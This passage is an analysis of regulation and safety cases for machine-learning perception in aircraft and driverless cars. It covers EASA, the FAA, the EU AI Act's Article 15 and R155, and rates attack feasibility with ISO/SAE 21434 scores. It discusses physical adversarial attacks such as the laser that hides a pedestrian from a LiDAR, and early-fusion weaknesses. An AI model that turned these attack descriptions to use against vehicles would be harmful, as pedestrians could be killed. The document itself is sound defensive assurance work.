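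Three further documents deal with machine learning, and none of them is a finished set of binding requirements for learned perception:

- EASA's concept paper of 2024 asks applicants to identify security risks that machine learning introduces and to show that the model behaves stably. It covers systems that assist a crew or work with one, but not aircraft that fly without human oversight. EASA followed it with a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, which it opened for consultation in November 2025.
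- SAE ARP6983, which its European co-publisher calls EUROCAE ED-324, is a joint standard for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still in draft in 2025. Its subject is the development process, and aviation has separate standards for security.
- The FAA, the US aviation authority, published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. A roadmap sets out the agency's own plans, so an applicant can't comply with it or violate it.

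An applicant who wants to certify a camera-based landing system has to agree with the authority on much of the evidence case by case.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This description covers both printed patterns and false LiDAR returns because it does not depend on how the input reaches the model.

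But Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars. Motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft are covered by older product laws, under which the Act's high-risk requirements have only an indirect effect. When the European Commission writes new detailed rules on AI safety components under these laws, it must take Article 15 into account. The Act amended general aviation law in the same way, so this also applies to crewed aircraft. Article 15 will therefore affect car makers only after the Commission has written its requirements into a vehicle regulation, which may be less strict.

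The article can apply directly to equipment outside the car. An AI system used as a safety component in the management of road traffic is itself classed as high-risk. A city that controls junctions with camera software may therefore have stronger legal protection against adversarial examples than the cars that pass through those junctions.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postpones these duties. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as traffic management, from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay matters less for cars than the exemption does.

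### Why is there no numerical target?

In a thesis, Gao criticised R155, ISO/SAE 21434 and two regulations on automated driving for barely addressing adversarial robustness. The thesis predates the 2026 rules, but the criticism still largely holds. R155 requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" but gives no figure. Each approval authority has to tell the others what minimum performance levels it applies, so some may have their own figures, but there is no common one. The amendments that GlobalAutoRegs lists for April and May 2026 concern other matters, such as converted vehicles, separately approved components and attacks on the companies that operate driverless cars.

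The 2026 rules deliberately set no numerical pass mark. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, their Japanese co-chair told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also notes that there is no single performance metric. The usual justification is that no single test can cover everything a driverless car may meet, and that fixed criteria would favour today's technology.

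A dispute over R155 shows the risk of making a rule too specific. In January 2023, the engineering association SAE International objected to how the regulation's annex dealt with false satellite signals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), SAE agreed that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence, but argued that the annex should not list the example until the technology was in wide use. The 2025 text still lists satellite messages and requires the vehicle to verify them, which most civil receivers cannot do.

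These are good reasons for caution, and neither a certified radius nor a failure rate would be a useful target against physical attacks. But the reasons don't rule out a requirement in physical units, for example that a car must stop in time when a specified device hides a pedestrian from any one of its sensors. Testers could check that on a test track, much as they do in a laboratory for EMC. The requirement would still cover only the specified device, and regulators would have to update it as attackers improve.

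### Rating the feasibility of an attack

Without a common target, the manufacturer has to judge which attacks to defend against. One of several methods in ISO/SAE 21434 rates attacks by how the attacker reaches the system, with attacks over a network rated most feasible and those that need physical access least feasible. A sticker on a stop sign has no obvious place on this scale, because the attacker needs neither a network nor access to the car.

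A better method for perception adds up points for five kinds of effort. The more points an attack collects, the less feasible it is:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 17 for six months, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for several experts |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if confidential, 11 if strictly confidential |
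| Access (window of opportunity) | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-built, 9 for several custom-built kinds |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The scores below are illustrative judgements of the attack in which Sato and colleagues used a tracking laser to hide a pedestrian from a moving car's LiDAR. They cover three attackers: one who has to develop the device, one who copies a published design, and one who can buy it ready-made.

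| Factor | Develops the device | Copies a design | Buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 21 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Low | High |

Access gets 4 points because the device needs a flat, straight road and a clear view of the sensor. If an assessor thinks such roads are easy to find and gives 1 point instead, the copied design's score drops to 18 and its feasibility rises to medium. The feasibility rating therefore depends on small judgements and can go from very low to high without any change to the car.

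The manufacturer then combines feasibility with the severity of the harm. In the standard's example matrix, an attack that could kill someone has a risk value of 2 out of 5 if its feasibility is very low, 3 if it is low and 5 if it is high. The manufacturer can reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk, but must give reasons for sharing or accepting it.

Other rating schemes can lead to different priorities. *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars*, from the security company Trend Micro, rates spoofed messages as one of the lower risks among the threats in R155 because such an attack has to be highly targeted. That reasoning makes sense for a manufacturer worried about its whole fleet, but it is less convincing for pedestrian safety because a single targeted attack can kill someone.

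### A safety case for a hidden pedestrian

A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose a manufacturer wants to argue the following about a hypothetical driverless shuttle:

*No attacker with one portable device at the roadside can hide a pedestrian from the shuttle long enough to cause a collision.*

The claim can be tested only in a specified context. In this example, the shuttle drives at up to 30 km/h on dry roads. It has a LiDAR and a camera with separate detectors, and it brakes if either detector reports a pedestrian. The pedestrian is standing in the shuttle's lane and is in view from 70 metres away. The attacker has not touched the shuttle.

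| Step in the argument | Supporting evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle stops within 10 metres | Brake tests and measured reaction times | Little, if the tests include worn tyres and a full load |
| 2. The LiDAR detects the pedestrian at least 10 metres ahead despite the attack | None that is strong enough | Published tests contradict this step |
| 3. The camera does so while the attacker is targeting the LiDAR | Ordinary detection tests | Many approaches with a real laser in operation |
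| 4. One device cannot deceive both sensors | Different physical principles, separate networks | A search for devices that affect both |
| 5. The list of attacks is complete | Risk assessment, published research, hired attackers | Proof, which no test can provide |

The first step is a conventional stopping-distance calculation. At 30 km/h, a shuttle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared travels 4.2 metres before the brakes engage and another 5.8 metres before it stops.

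The second step fails. At 60 km/h, Sato and colleagues' laser hid the pedestrian from one LiDAR's detector completely until 30 metres, then 96% and 85% of the time over the next two 10-metre stretches. A shuttle at 30 km/h spends 1.2 seconds in each of these two stretches, which gives a LiDAR with ten frames per second 12 chances in each. If the same rates held and the frames were independent, the pedestrian would stay hidden throughout with a probability of

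$$0.96^{12} \times 0.85^{12} \approx 0.09.$$

A 9% chance of a collision is far too high, and an attacker with a better laser would raise it. The manufacturer should therefore drop the second step and assume that the attacker defeats the LiDAR completely.

The argument now depends on the camera detecting the pedestrian. To show with 95% confidence that it misses the pedestrian in at most one of 1,000 attacked approaches, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 approaches without a miss. If a defence passed all of only four runs, the number Sato and colleagues made at each speed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. Simulation can supply more runs, but someone has to check that the simulated laser affects the camera as a real one does. The 3,000 approaches also cover only the attack and lighting tested.

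The fourth step depends on how the software combines the sensors. The shuttle's separate detectors avoid the weakness of early fusion that Cheng and colleagues exploited, but the manufacturer has to show that no later module lets one sensor override the other. For example, the benefit of separate detectors would be lost if a tracker dropped a pedestrian because the LiDAR reported free space.

Because of the fifth step, the manufacturer can't keep the words "no attacker" in its claim. With all the evidence in place, it could claim that an attacker who uses one of the listed devices causes a collision in at most one of 1,000 approaches. The manufacturer would still have to accept three risks, and the authority would have to review them: the collisions that this claim allows, an attacker with two coordinated devices, and a method that nobody has listed. Monitoring in service can reveal some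 of these attacks, but only after they have happened. The manufacturer would have to record the raw sensor data before every collision or emergency stop, and reopen the safety case if someone demonstrated a two-device attack on a moving car.

Because either sensor can trigger the brakes, an attacker can also stop the shuttle more easily by faking a pedestrian. The shuttle therefore needs a second safety case for unnecessary braking, which could make passengers fall or cause cars following too closely to hit it.
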